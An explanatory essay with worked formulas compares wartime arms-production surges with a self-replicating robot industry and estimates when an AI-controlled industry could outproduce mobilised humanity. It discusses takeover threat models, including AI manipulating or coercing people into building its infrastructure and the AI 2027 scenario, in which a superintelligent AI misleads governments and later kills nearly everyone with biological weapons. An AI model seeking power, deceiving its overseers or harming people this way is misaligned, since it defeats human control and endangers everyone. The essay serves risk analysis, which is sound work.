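# Wartime production surges compared with the compounding growth of a self-replicating robot industry

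## Wartime surges and self-replicating industry

Industrial mobilisation is the conversion of a peacetime economy to arms production. Countries that mobilised for major wars multiplied their arms output several times over within a few years, and then output levelled off. A self-replicating industry, which does not yet exist, would be a network of mines, power plants, factories and robots that could build more of each without human labour. It could start very small, and its output would keep doubling as long as it had materials, energy and room. In the study of AI risk, the comparison bears on how long human industry would outproduce a small robot industry controlled by an AI that came into conflict with humanity.

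In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough Forethought research note on how fast automated industry might grow, Davidson and Hadshar observe that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. The faster robot industry grows, the sooner such a takeover becomes possible. Similar arithmetic applies between states. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

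People disagree about when such an industry might exist. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate a closely related milestone, when AI systems could maintain and expand their own physical base with no human help. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty. Their disagreement is about when the growth could start, and it doesn't affect how that growth would compare with a wartime surge.

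### One hundred against one

Suppose human industry makes 100 units a year of some good, say military drones. It mobilises, raises output in a straight line to 1,000 units a year over three years, and then holds it there. A robot industry starts at 1 unit a year and doubles its output every six months.

| Years since the start | Human output per year | Robot output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
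| 1 | 400 | 4 |
| 2 | 700 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,024 |

For most of this period the robot industry looks negligible. The human lead grows at first, from 100 to 1 to 125 to 1 after six months, and the gap in units keeps widening for three years. The robot industry then catches up in four doublings.

Four quantities determine the crossover, the moment when the robot industry's rate of output equals that of human industry. The surge multiple, here ten, is the factor by which mobilisation raises human output before it levels off. The ramp time, here three years, is how long that rise takes. The starting share, here 1%, is the robot industry's initial output as a fraction of human output of the same kind before the surge. The doubling time, here six months, is how long the robot industry takes to double its output. With these values, the crossover comes after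 just under five years. Six months is a fast doubling time, though. Forethought tentatively estimates that an early robot industry would take on the order of a year to double, which would put the crossover at about ten years.

### Why the human curve flattens

The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency defines industrial mobilisation as shifting industry, including materials, labour, capital and factories, from peacetime work to supplying a military programme. This differs from sending existing forces to the front, which Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, calls "operational mobilisation". Harrison uses "strategic mobilisation" for a rapid rise in military spending, personnel and weapons production.

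Much of the increase comes out of the civilian economy. Kyriakopoulos and Losman (2005), in *The Economics of Mobilization in the Information Age*, describe mobilisation as a shift of resources from civilian to military uses, and that shift explains how the multiple can be so large. If a country that produces 1,000 units of output a year, 20 of them arms, moves to 400 units of arms, its arms output rises twentyfold even with no economic growth. If the economy also grows by half and 40% of the larger total goes to arms, arms output reaches 600 units, a thirtyfold rise. The United States followed this pattern in the Second World War. According to Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, national output grew by 52% between 1939 and 1944, while munitions production rose from almost nothing to nearly that of all other belligerents combined.

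The same arithmetic produces the plateau. A country can raise military spending from 2% to 40% of GDP only once. Harrison puts the ceiling at very roughly 35 to 45%, and adds that the true figure depends on the country, the length of the war and outside aid. Once spending reaches the ceiling, arms output can grow only about as fast as the economy.

Production often stalls well before a country reaches any such ceiling. The quickest way to get more from an existing plant is to run it for longer. Kyriakopoulos and Losman use the word "surge" only for this stage, in which all the extra output comes from existing capacity. But a factory that goes from one eight-hour shift to three is then running all day and has no more hours to add. Costs per unit also rise, because machines need more repair and tired or inexperienced workers get less done. Suppliers limit a plant's output too. Shortages of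 metal castings, bearings, fasteners, titanium and cobalt have all delayed American arms production. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon asked almost every major contractor to speed up at once. Defence orders in October were about three times those of August, and a backlog formed among the small firms that make parts for the large ones.

Converting civilian plants to war production raises the limit for a time. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026) examines how American car makers made this switch, with tanks as a main example. Governments also build new factories. But all these plants need workers, and a country at war has a limited number of people, some of whom it wants in the armed forces. It can train workers and draw more people into paid work, but it cannot raise a new generation of adults in the time a war lasts.

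### Why the robot curve need not

Binder argues that today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces because extra factories would have no one to staff them. If robots could do the work, industry could produce its own workers. It could then reinvest its output in more capacity of every kind, including labour, and growth would compound.

Forethought expects self-replicating robot industry to consist of many factories and machines that make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group. It considers a single machine that assembles its own copy unlikely. Binder's more technical study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), describes this loop in ordinary industrial terms. Steel requires ore, coal and electricity, machinery requires steel and electronics, and a new factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. The network as a whole can make more of every part it contains,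 although no part copies itself.

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting work from a NASA summer study, proposed an early design for a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". Mining robots would strip soil and haul it to a chemical plant. The plant would extract the useful elements, a fabrication section would turn them into parts and electronics, and an assembly section would turn the parts into machines. The design also needed a power plant, a central computer, a grid of navigation beacons and robots to pave the ground ahead of the expanding site. The three production sections had to grow at the same relative rate.

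A self-replicating industry grows like compound interest. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how a population grows from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16 if every machine builds one copy of itself per cycle. The total depends heavily on how soon new equipment starts work. By the book's figures, twenty cycles yield about a million machines if each starts building as soon as it is complete, but only about ten thousand if each must first wait a cycle. If finished sections start work before the rest of the machine is ready, the total would be several hundred times the million. A real industry would mix all of these cases, so a single overall figure is more useful. The natural one, which Carl Shulman gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, is the time that computers, robots, factories and their supporting equipment would need to produce an equal quantity of the same.

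### Closure

All this assumes that the network can supply itself. Engineers use the term closure for the share of its own inputs that a system can make. Freitas and Merkle divide the requirement into matter, energy and information. The industry must be able to produce every material component, generate enough power in the right forms, and command and control every step. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper first presented at a 2015 space conference, requires a fully closed factory to make all of its parts and every tool used to make them. The NASA study added tests of quantity and speed, because a factory that can make each of its parts will still not double on schedule if it makes too few or makes them too slowly.

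Freitas and Merkle quote a short argument from the engineer Friedman that full closure is possible. All the factories in the United States, taken together, can plainly produce more factories, or there would be none. This is persuasive for materials and energy, but people run those factories, and Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating even when humans control it. An industry in conflict with humanity could not rely on human workers, so it would have to replace their labour too. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that if people withdrew from any major sector today, its output would fall by 100%. She expects machines to reach what she calls adequacy, where they can just keep a sector producing on their own, well before they can do so efficiently. A barely adequate robot industry might be closed and still double very slowly.

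An early self-replicating industry would more likely have partial closure, meaning it could make some but not all of its own parts. Preliminary studies of manufacturing in space, which Freitas and Merkle review, concluded that 90 to 96% closure was attainable in particular applications. The remainder, known as "vitamin parts", would come from outside. Microchips are at the top of most lists of vitamin parts because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment.

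Relying on outside suppliers for a few per cent of its parts may matter little to a self-replicating industry in peacetime, but it could decide the outcome of a conflict. A 100-ton industry with 96% closure needs 4 tons of outside parts for its first doubling, 8 for its second and 2,048 for its tenth. If the supplier is also the enemy, growth lasts only as long as the stockpile. A stockpile of 60 tons would cover four doublings, but five would take 124 tons.

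### Yearly output, accumulated stock, and arms

The table above shows flows, or output per year. Armies fight with stocks, which are what they held at the start plus everything made since, minus what they have lost or used up. A side can match its opponent's output while still holding a smaller stock. When the robot industry's annual output draws level at about five years, human industry has made about 3,650 units since the start and the robot industry about 740. If neither side loses anything, the totals become equal only after about 6.4 years, which is called the cumulative crossover. An existing human stockpile would delay that date further, while heavy losses would bring it forward. Where equipment survives for only a few weeks, the stock on hand is little more than recent output, so the flow is the better guide.

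The robot industry's starting share and the surge multiple should also be measured against the same output, whether arms or total. In the country with 1,000 units of total output and 20 of arms, a robot industry equal to 1% of arms output makes 0.2 units a year, while one equal to 1% of total output makes 10, fifty times as much. At six months per doubling, the smaller industry would need nearly three years to reach the size of the larger. The choice also changes the surge multiple, since mobilisation raised arms output thirtyfold in the example but total output by only half.

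Any output the robot industry uses for weapons is unavailable for growth. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double roughly every year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. The figure of 1,024 after five years is best read as capacity that the industry could turn to arms production, which would slow its growth from then on.

### What the comparison leaves out

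Production matters a great deal in a long war, but it does not alone decide who wins. Harrison describes mobilisation as a contest in which each side also tries to disrupt and degrade the other's output, and the table does not account for bombed factories or cut power lines. According to Gropman, American industry's most important wartime advantage was the two oceans that kept bombers away. A young robot industry might have no such protection. Existing forces could also decide a war before either a wartime surge or self-replication had raised output much.

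The two sides may overlap more than the table shows. In the build-up Shulman describes, AI systems direct human workers through headsets and convert car factories to robot production, so the early robot industry is largely human industry run by AI.

An AI might also seek power without outproducing anyone. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for essential physical work, and that they might manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure they lacked. She considers self-sufficiency strictly necessary only for an AI that meant to kill everyone, since the dead would include the people who kept its power plants running.

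## How to calculate when the robot industry overtakes

Calculating the crossover requires the four quantities from the drone example: the surge multiple (M), the ramp time (R), the starting share (s) and the doubling time (D). The dates below are based on assumed values for these quantities and are not forecasts.

### The two curves

If we measure output in units of human industry's output before the surge, human industry starts at 1 and the robot industry at s. After t years the robot industry has doubled t/D times, so its output is s × 2^(t/D). In the drone example, that is 0.01 × 64 = 0.64 after three years.

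Human output rises to M times its starting level over R years and then stays there. In the drone example it rose in a straight line, but the algebra is simpler if it rises by the same percentage every year, which gives M^(t/R) during the ramp. A tenfold surge over three years then reaches 2.15 times the starting level after one year and 4.64 times after two. The choice of curve makes no difference if the crossover comes after the ramp, and little if it comes during it. With the same surge, a starting share of 1% and a robot industry that doubles every three months, the crossover comes at 2.30 years on the percentage curve and 2.42 on the straight line.

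Real surges follow neither curve exactly. In *A Volume Index of the Total Munitions Output of the United Kingdom*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1989) revised and extended a secret wartime index of British arms production. By his figures, output rose fourfold in the first 18 months of the war and peaked in early 1944 at more than six times its level in late 1939. A sixfold rise over three years at a constant percentage rate would have reached only 2.4 times the starting level by month 18. British output therefore grew faster at first than the formula assumes, and much more slowly later.

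Three years is a round figure for the ramp. Gropman dates the peak of American munitions output to late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor. But industrial mobilisation had begun more than 18 months before the attack, according to *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSBA. Counting from then gives about three and a half years.

### Getting the doubling time right

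Estimates of robot-industry growth often come as a continuous yearly growth rate, g. The doubling time in years is ln 2, about 0.693, divided by g. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a rate of 0.61 for an automated American economy that runs its plants as they run now, which means a doubling time of 1.1 years. If every plant ran every hour of the week with no downtime, the rate would be 1.38 and the doubling time half a year. Because growth compounds within the year, a rate of 0.61 would raise output by about 84% a year, not 61%.

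The time an industry needs to build a copy of itself, or one cycle, can also differ from its doubling time, depending on how soon new equipment starts work. If each copy starts work only when complete, the industry doubles in one cycle. Freitas and Merkle show that if the first half of the copy starts work halfway through, the industry grows to 2.25 times its original size in one cycle. Building the copy in thirds gives 2.37 times and in quarters 2.44. As the pieces get smaller, the total approaches e, about 2.72, and the doubling time approaches 0.69 of a cycle. If each finished copy must wait a full cycle before starting work, doubling takes about 1.44 cycles.

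These differences change the crossover date. A robot industry with a one-year building cycle and a starting share of 1% catches up with a tenfold surge after 6.9 years if every part starts work immediately, 10.0 years if only finished copies work, and 14.4 years if finished copies must first wait a cycle. An estimate of "about a year to replicate" is consistent with all three figures.

The calculations below use doubling times of 3, 6 and 12 months. Twelve months is close to Binder's figure for current operations, and six months is close to the theoretical limit for existing plants. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman argued that AI-directed industry would cut its doubling time to less than a year and then to a matter of months. Three months is one interpretation of that later doubling time.

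### A crossover after the surge has levelled off

Once human output has reached M, the crossover is the moment when

s × 2^(t/D) = M

Dividing both sides by s leaves 2^(t/D) = M/s. The logarithm to base 2, written log₂, counts how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to a given number, so log₂ 8 is 3 and log₂ 10 is about 3.32. Taking it on both sides gives t/D = log₂(M/s), and therefore

**t = D × log₂(M/s)**

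M/s is the factor by which the robot industry's initial output must grow to match human output at the peak of the surge. In the drone example, it is 10 divided by 0.01, or 1,000. Growing 1,000-fold takes 9.97 doublings, or 4.98 years at six months per doubling.

The formula multiplies the number of doublings needed by the length of each. If the doublings differ in length, one can add their lengths instead. The robot industry would overtake sooner than the formula gives if its doubling time shrank as it grew, and later if its doubling time lengthened.

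### A crossover during the ramp

A fast-growing robot industry might catch up before the surge is complete. In that case both outputs are still rising, and the condition is

s × 2^(t/D) = M^(t/R)

Taking log₂ of both sides turns this into t/D − log₂(1/s) = t × log₂(M)/R. Collecting the terms in t gives

**t = log₂(1/s) ÷ (1/D − log₂(M)/R)**

The top of this fraction is the number of doublings that separate the two industries at the start. In the bottom, 1/D is how many times a year the robot industry doubles, and log₂(M)/R is how many times a year human industry doubles while it mobilises. The difference between them is how many doublings the robot industry gains on human industry each year.

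A robot industry that starts at 10% of the size of human industry is 3.32 doublings behind. If it doubles every three months while human industry grows tenfold over three years, the robot industry doubles 4 times a year and human industry 1.11 times. The robot industry therefore gains 2.89 doublings a year and draws level after 1.15 years.

The difference between the two growth rates is therefore what matters. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national economies. If American GDP is eight times British GDP and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio will always be eight.

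A mobilising economy can grow very fast for a while. Growing tenfold in three years is equivalent to doubling every 10.8 months, so a robot industry that doubles every twelve months falls further behind during the surge. If human output starts at 100 times the robot industry's, it is 125 times as large three years later, even though the robot industry has grown eightfold. Judged by this ratio alone, the surge would appear to be winning. If human output only tripled in three years, doubling every 22.7 months, the same robot industry would gain ground from the start and cut the ratio from 100 to 37.5.

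Some wartime production grew even faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. That means output doubled about every eight months. A robot industry that doubled more slowly would fall further behind in fighter production for as long as the wartime growth lasted.

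If human industry doubles at least as fast as the robot industry, the ramp formula's denominator is zero or negative and no crossover can happen during the ramp. If the formula gives an answer longer than R, that answer is wrong because the surge has already levelled off by then. For example, with a 10% start, a six-month doubling time and a tenfold surge, the ramp formula gives 3.72 years. But human output stopped rising at year three, so the first formula gives the correct answer, 3.32 years.

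Which formula applies depends on the robot industry's output at the end of the ramp, s × 2^(R/D). If that output is above M, the crossover has already happened.

### Dates for a three-year ramp

The table gives the years until crossover for a three-year ramp. The column without a surge shows how long the robot industry would take to reach ordinary human output. With a surge, any crossover in under three years happens during the ramp.

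| Starting share | Doubling time | No surge | Threefold surge | Tenfold surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 6 months | 1.66 | 2.26 | 3.32 |
| 10% | 12 months | 3.32 | 4.91 | 6.64 |
| 1% | 3 months | 1.66 | 1.91 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 6 months | 3.32 | 4.11 | 4.98 |
| 1% | 12 months | 6.64 | 8.23 | 9.97 |
| 0.1% | 3 months | 2.49 | 2.87 | 3.32 |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 4.98 | 5.78 | 6.64 |
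| 0.1% | 12 months | 9.97 | 11.55 | 13.29 |

With either surge, the robot industry overtakes after about one to about thirteen years. The second decimal lets readers check the arithmetic, but the inputs are far less precise than that.

### Which quantity matters most

The doubling time, D, has by far the strongest effect. Once the surge has levelled off, the time to crossover is proportional to D. If the robot industry starts at 1% of human industry's output and human industry then grows tenfold, increasing D from six months to twelve postpones the crossover by five years. With D still at six months, human industry would have to grow ten-thousandfold instead of tenfold to get the same delay.

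The doubling time matters even more when the crossover falls within the ramp. If the robot industry starts at 10% of human output and human output surges tenfold, lengthening the doubling time from three months to six nearly triples the wait, from 1.15 to 3.32 years, because human output then finishes rising before the robot industry overtakes it.

Reinvestment also affects the crossover date through the doubling time. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. At that rate, with a 1% start and a tenfold surge, the crossover comes after 16.6 years instead of 10.

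The surge multiple and the starting share matter much less, because they affect the date only through a logarithm. The robot industry needs 3.32 more doublings to overtake if it faces a tenfold surge, once that surge is complete, or if its starting share is one-tenth as large. Numbers therefore repeat in the table. For example, a robot industry that starts at 1% and faces a tenfold surge overtakes on the same date as one that starts at 0.1% and faces no surge.

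The time those 3.32 doublings take again depends on D. A completed tenfold surge delays the overtaking by about ten months if the robot industry doubles every three months, twenty months if it doubles every six, and forty months if it doubles every twelve.

The overtaking date depends on the logarithm of the starting share s, so even a large error in s shifts the date relatively little. A twofold error shifts it by one doubling time, and a hundredfold error by only 6.64 doubling times, or 3.3 years if each is six months. The logarithm does not reduce the effect of an error in the doubling time itself.

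The first formula doesn't include the ramp time. If the surge ends well before the crossover, the date is the same whether the ramp took two years or three. The ramp time does affect how much the human side accumulates before the crossover, and it matters a good deal if mobilisation starts late.

Output doesn't stay perfectly flat after a real surge, but this has only a modest effect on the crossover date. Forethought puts the doubling time of national economies in recent history at roughly 30 years. If human output kept growing at that pace after the surge, a crossover at 10.0 years would move to 10.2. Output can also fall. British munitions output fell steadily after March 1944, and by May 1945 it was about two-fifths below its peak and lower than in early 1942. A drop of that size would bring the crossover forward by a little over four months if the robot industry doubled every six months.

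Units of output also differ in military value. The economist Austin Robinson, who created the British index, later told Mark Harrison that a ministry could always raise the total by making more of things nobody wanted. Moving a factory from an obsolete bomber to a modern one reduced the number of aircraft but may have increased their military value. The robot industry may therefore overtake in units and in fighting power at different times. This is easy to correct for, because a quality advantage has the same effect as a larger starting share. If one robot-made drone does the work of two human-made ones, the robot industry overtakes in fighting power one doubling time sooner than in units.

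### When total output becomes equal

To find the cumulative crossover, one adds up the output under each curve.

During the ramp, human industry produces R × (M − 1)/ln M years' worth of its pre-surge output. For a tenfold surge over three years, that is 11.7 years' worth, and each year after the ramp adds another 10. The robot industry's total after t years is s × (D/ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1). Setting the two totals equal gives an equation that can't be solved for t with ordinary algebra, but you can solve it quickly by trying values in a spreadsheet.

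With a starting share of 0.1%, a doubling time of six months and a tenfold surge, the two industries' production rates become equal after 6.6 years. By then human industry has made about 48 years' worth of its pre-surge output, and the robot industry has made about 7 years' worth by the same measure. Their cumulative totals become equal only after about 8.2 years, when the robot industry is producing nearly nine times as fast as human industry.

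The robot industry's cumulative output is so small at the crossover because nearly all of it is recent. With a six-month doubling time, everything the industry has ever made equals less than nine months of production at its current rate. By then, human industry has run at or near full output for years.

The robot industry's total output matches humanity's later than its production rate does, and this delay grows with the doubling time. For the same starting share and surge, the delay is about 8 months if the industry doubles every three months, 19 months if it doubles every six, and 40 months if it doubles every twelve. A robot industry that doubles every twelve months can therefore outproduce humanity for more than three years and still have made less in total.

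An existing human stockpile has little effect at the faster growth rates. Suppose the human side starts with ten years' worth of peacetime output in its warehouses, and none of it wears out. In the six-month case, this delays the cumulative crossover by about six weeks, because by then the robot industry makes more than ten years' worth of peacetime human output in six weeks.

### A delay before doubling begins

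The formulas let the robot industry start doubling on the first day. If it needs a period of preparation first, with no growth, the date after the surge becomes

t = delay + D × log₂(M/s)

Each year of delay makes the crossover a year later. In the case above, it moves from 6.6 years to 7.6 with a one-year delay and 8.6 with a two-year delay.

During the ramp, a delay to the robot industry pushes the crossover back by more than the length of the delay, because human output keeps climbing. With a 1% start, a three-month doubling time and a tenfold surge, a six-month delay moves the crossover from 2.30 to 2.99 years, which is more than eight months later.

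Delaying the start of a fast-growing robot industry by a year can postpone the overtaking by more than a large wartime mobilisation would. If the industry doubles every six months, a year's delay sets it back two doublings, which has the same effect as a fourfold surge in wartime production. If it doubles every three months, a year's delay has the same effect as a sixteenfold surge.

Building factories delays production. Denain and Rivière estimate that with enough money and urgency, a new robot factory could open within 6 to 9 months in China, while most Western countries would need two years or more. Converting a Western car plant might take 6 to 10 months. In their scenario, demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and much of 2028 goes into building capacity, which leaves about two years of full-speed production of humanoid robots by the end of 2030. Extrapolating from past surges alone,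 they get 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by that date. After allowing for construction and shortages of precision gears, they consider 5 to 10 million plausible.

These figures are based on ordinary human managers and workers throughout and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They can therefore help estimate how long a robot industry might wait for its first factories, but are little help in estimating how fast it would double afterwards. Outside investment could also enlarge the industry during the wait, in which case it would lose less growth by waiting.

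Slow early doublings have the same effect as a delay. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the American economy might change after full automation and finds that energy production could double within roughly four years, then again in about half that time. Growth starts slowly because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines, and it has to change that mix before it can grow at full speed. If a robot industry's first doubling took four years, its second took two, and each later one took a year, it would fall four years behind an industry that doubled every year from the start. With a 1% start and a tenfold surge, the crossover would move from 10 years to 14. A small industry that began with a better mix of machines might avoid much of this delay.

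Binder also argues that slow adoption of the technology would at worst delay an industrial explosion. This follows mathematically if the delay doesn't change the later doubling time. In a conflict, though, a delay of a few years could decide which side had the larger arsenal.

### What a late surge costs

The human side might also start late, because a government has little reason to convert its economy to arms production while the robot industry is small.

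Delaying the surge doesn't change the crossover as long as the surge still finishes before it. In the case with a 0.1% start, a six-month doubling time and a tenfold surge, the robot industry reaches the surge's full height after 6.64 years, so a three-year surge can begin at any time before year 3.64 without moving the crossover. If the surge begins at year 4, the crossover comes earlier, at 6.2 years, when human output has risen only about 5.4-fold.

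Waiting past that point quickly reduces the time a surge can gain. A full surge postpones the overtaking by 20 months, but waiting just 16 months, from year 3.64 to year 4.98, loses all of that gain, because by year 4.98 the robot industry has already passed ordinary human output.

| Surge begins in year | Crossover (years) | Cumulative crossover (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
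| 3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The last column shows that even a delay that doesn't change the crossover shortens the human side's lead in total output. Waiting until year 3 shortens it by six months, because the human side goes three years without the extra production.

The latest safe time to start the surge can also be expressed as a size of the robot industry. The surge has to start R years before the crossover, when the robot industry still has R/D doublings to go, so the industry's output is then M ÷ 2^(R/D) times ordinary human output. For a tenfold surge over three years and a six-month doubling time, that is 10/64, or about 16% of ordinary human output. This threshold doesn't depend on the robot industry's starting share.

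With a three-month doubling time, the threshold falls to 0.24%. A government that waited until the robot industry was 1% the size of its own industry would be too late to complete the surge in time. With a twelve-month doubling time, the threshold is 125%. Human industry could begin the surge even after the robot industry had caught up, and regain the lead for a while, because it would double slightly faster than the robot industry during the ramp. How long people can wait for clear evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the robot industry's doubling time.

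The United States entered the First World War in 1917 with no plan for coordinating industrial mobilisation, and its war production would have peaked around 1919 or 1920, according to CSBA. By the armistice in November 1918, American troops had fought largely with British and French weapons. In the Second World War, it helped a great deal that mobilisation began before Pearl Harbor, because new capacity appeared only one to two years after Congress had funded it.

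Preparation can recover some of the lost time by shortening the ramp. Between the wars the US Army surveyed factories, studied how they would make particular weapons and placed small trial orders. Army officials later estimated that the production studies alone had saved at least three months, and the gunmaker Winchester thought its trial order had saved it a year in expanding output of the M1 rifle. In the example where the surge begins in year 4, a ramp three months shorter would move the crossover from 6.2 years to about 6.5. A ramp a year shorter would move it back to the full 6.6 years, because the surge would be complete by year 6.

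## The case that compounding growth overtakes any surge

A self-replicating industry that keeps doubling for long enough will overtake a wartime surge of any size, because passing a larger surge takes only a few more doublings.

Arithmetic guarantees only that growth that keeps compounding eventually overtakes a surge that levels off. Anyone who expects the robot industry to do so within years must also argue that automation removes the limit that makes human output level off, and that the doublings would be short. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made both arguments on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. Davidson and Hadshar reached similar conclusions in 2025, as did *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Shulman and *AI 2027* both cite the Second World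 War, but mostly as a precedent for how a robot industry could get its first factories.

### Removing the shortage of workers

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*), Shulman, too, said that a shortage of workers limits ordinary industrial growth. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the human population grows by only about 1% a year.

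If machines did all the work, this limit would disappear, and doubling the robots, computers, factories and power plants together should roughly double output. The AI wouldn't need to be especially brilliant for this to happen. Shulman compares it to Japan, whose economy is much larger than Singapore's because Japan has many times as many people doing similar things.

Natural resources would still limit growth, but at a far higher level. By Shulman's figures, humanity uses on the order of 10 trillion watts, while about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would supply a thousand times current use. At today's energy use per unit of output, a robot industry as large as the whole human economy could double about ten more times before it needed more than that 5%.

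Shulman thinks the build-up would begin with something like a wartime conversion. The world makes only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but more than 60 million cars. He estimates that car makers could produce a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to robots and made the same mass of machinery. This is roughly consistent with the weight of the cars, since 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each come to 90 million tonnes, or 90 kg per robot. Shulman concedes that high-end robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but he expects savings on wages to offset some of the difference.

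American industry converted to war production over several years without superhuman managers, and he expects AI to manage such a conversion better. At first, people would do the physical work under AI direction. Most people now work in offices or spend little of their factory shift on physical movement, so there is a lot of unused manual labour to direct. Forethought puts the one-time gain from AI direction at about tenfold. That gain would level off like any other surge, but the extra output could go into building robots, which would then take over the physical work.

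### Payback times and doubling times

Shulman's case for short doubling times starts from payback time, the time a machine takes to produce output worth its own cost. A robot that works around the clock as well as a top factory worker might do a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year. If it cost $50,000, it would pay for itself within months. In a similar example from Binder, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker paid $30 an hour and pays for itself in six weeks.

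A payback time of six weeks does not mean that industry could double in six weeks. These calculations value the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became common, and take the robot's price from an economy that grows slowly. A manufacturer today might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of output. To double in one year, an industry must build a whole new factory for that year's output, so Shulman multiplies the capital cost by about ten.

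He then argues that other savings would cancel the increase. Mass production, better designs and no longer paying for human expertise could cut costs tenfold or more. A $50,000 robot would then cost $5,000, and the capital adjustment would bring it back to $50,000. From this he estimates a doubling time of less than a year, and later of months.

The tenfold saving is a judgement about future technology, and the result is sensitive to it. If a robot does $200,000 worth of work a year and its whole price is treated as capital cost, it pays for itself in 3 months with the full saving, 10 months with a threefold saving, and two and a half years with no saving.

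The margin is much wider for computer chips. In 2024 an advanced AI chip cost about $30,000, and if it could do the work of a professional paid $100 an hour, it would earn that back in 300 hours. Its price could rise several times and the payback would still be short. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that robots are a less extreme case. For energy, the best solar panels in sunny places take about two-thirds of a year to generate the energy used to make them. This time also gets longer in a rapid expansion, because the energy used to build each new panel factory is spread over fewer panels. But panels cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now, and Shulman thinks another tenfold improvement or so could bring the doubling time for energy down to about a month.

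Wiblin objected that complex organisms multiply more slowly than simple ones. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, while human populations take many years. An economy that has to reproduce chip factories and steel mills might grow slowly for the same reason. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to limited food and the time needed for learning. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults in about six weeks. Children need years of education, whereas a trained AI can be copied onto each new computer. This weakens the biological case for slow doubling, but working out how fast steel mills can multiply requires estimates from industry itself.

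### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a timeline for this growth. It has two endings. In the one they considered more likely, a superintelligent AI controls most of the leading American AI company by mid-2028. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries then set up special economic zones where AI plans production and few regulations apply. The AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

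If the zones had to supply themselves, their economy would double in about a year. Trade with the human economy shortens the doubling time. This effect should be largest early on, when the robot economy depends on outside shipments and can buy and reuse plenty of existing equipment. An open conflict would end the trade and this advantage.

The other ending describes the conversion in more detail. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so an AI company that bought and converted a tenth of the car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. The company begins doing this in February 2028 and projects a million a month by mid-year, counting humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment. To grow from 100,000 to a million in four or five months, output would have to double 3.32 times, or once every five or six weeks, which is far faster than once a year. The robot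 economy therefore begins with its own surge, using factories that people built, and the one-year doubling time applies to the growth that follows.

An appendix compares this with the Second World War. The authors assume that conversion would run about five times as fast as it did then because a million superintelligences would manage it, so a three-year ramp would take about seven months. They call the fivefold speedup a reasonable guess and say they are very uncertain. They have little evidence for it. One piece is a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk had built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, which they take "with a massive grain of salt".

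A million robots a month would also strain today's suppliers. Denain and Rivière estimate that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, though they expect this limit to rise with demand. A million a month is 24 times that limit, but some of the robots in the scenario need fewer of these gears or none.

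In *AI 2027*, people finance the zones, help build them and keep trading with them, so the robots never have to outproduce a hostile humanity. In 2030, after building enough industry to survive alone, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The scenario therefore illustrates how fast robot industry might grow with human help, and is much weaker evidence about growth against human resistance.

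### A car factory's weight in cars

The appendix lists several reference points for how quickly a robot economy could double. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, and China's has sometimes doubled in less than ten. Some plants and insects double in weeks. The most relevant comparison is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year by the appendix's estimate.

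One estimate of how long a factory takes to produce its own weight is based on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor space and makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor space. At the same weight per square foot, the Tesla factory would weigh about 590,000 tons and would produce that weight in cars in under five months. A factory probably weighs less per square foot than a skyscraper, which would make the time shorter still.

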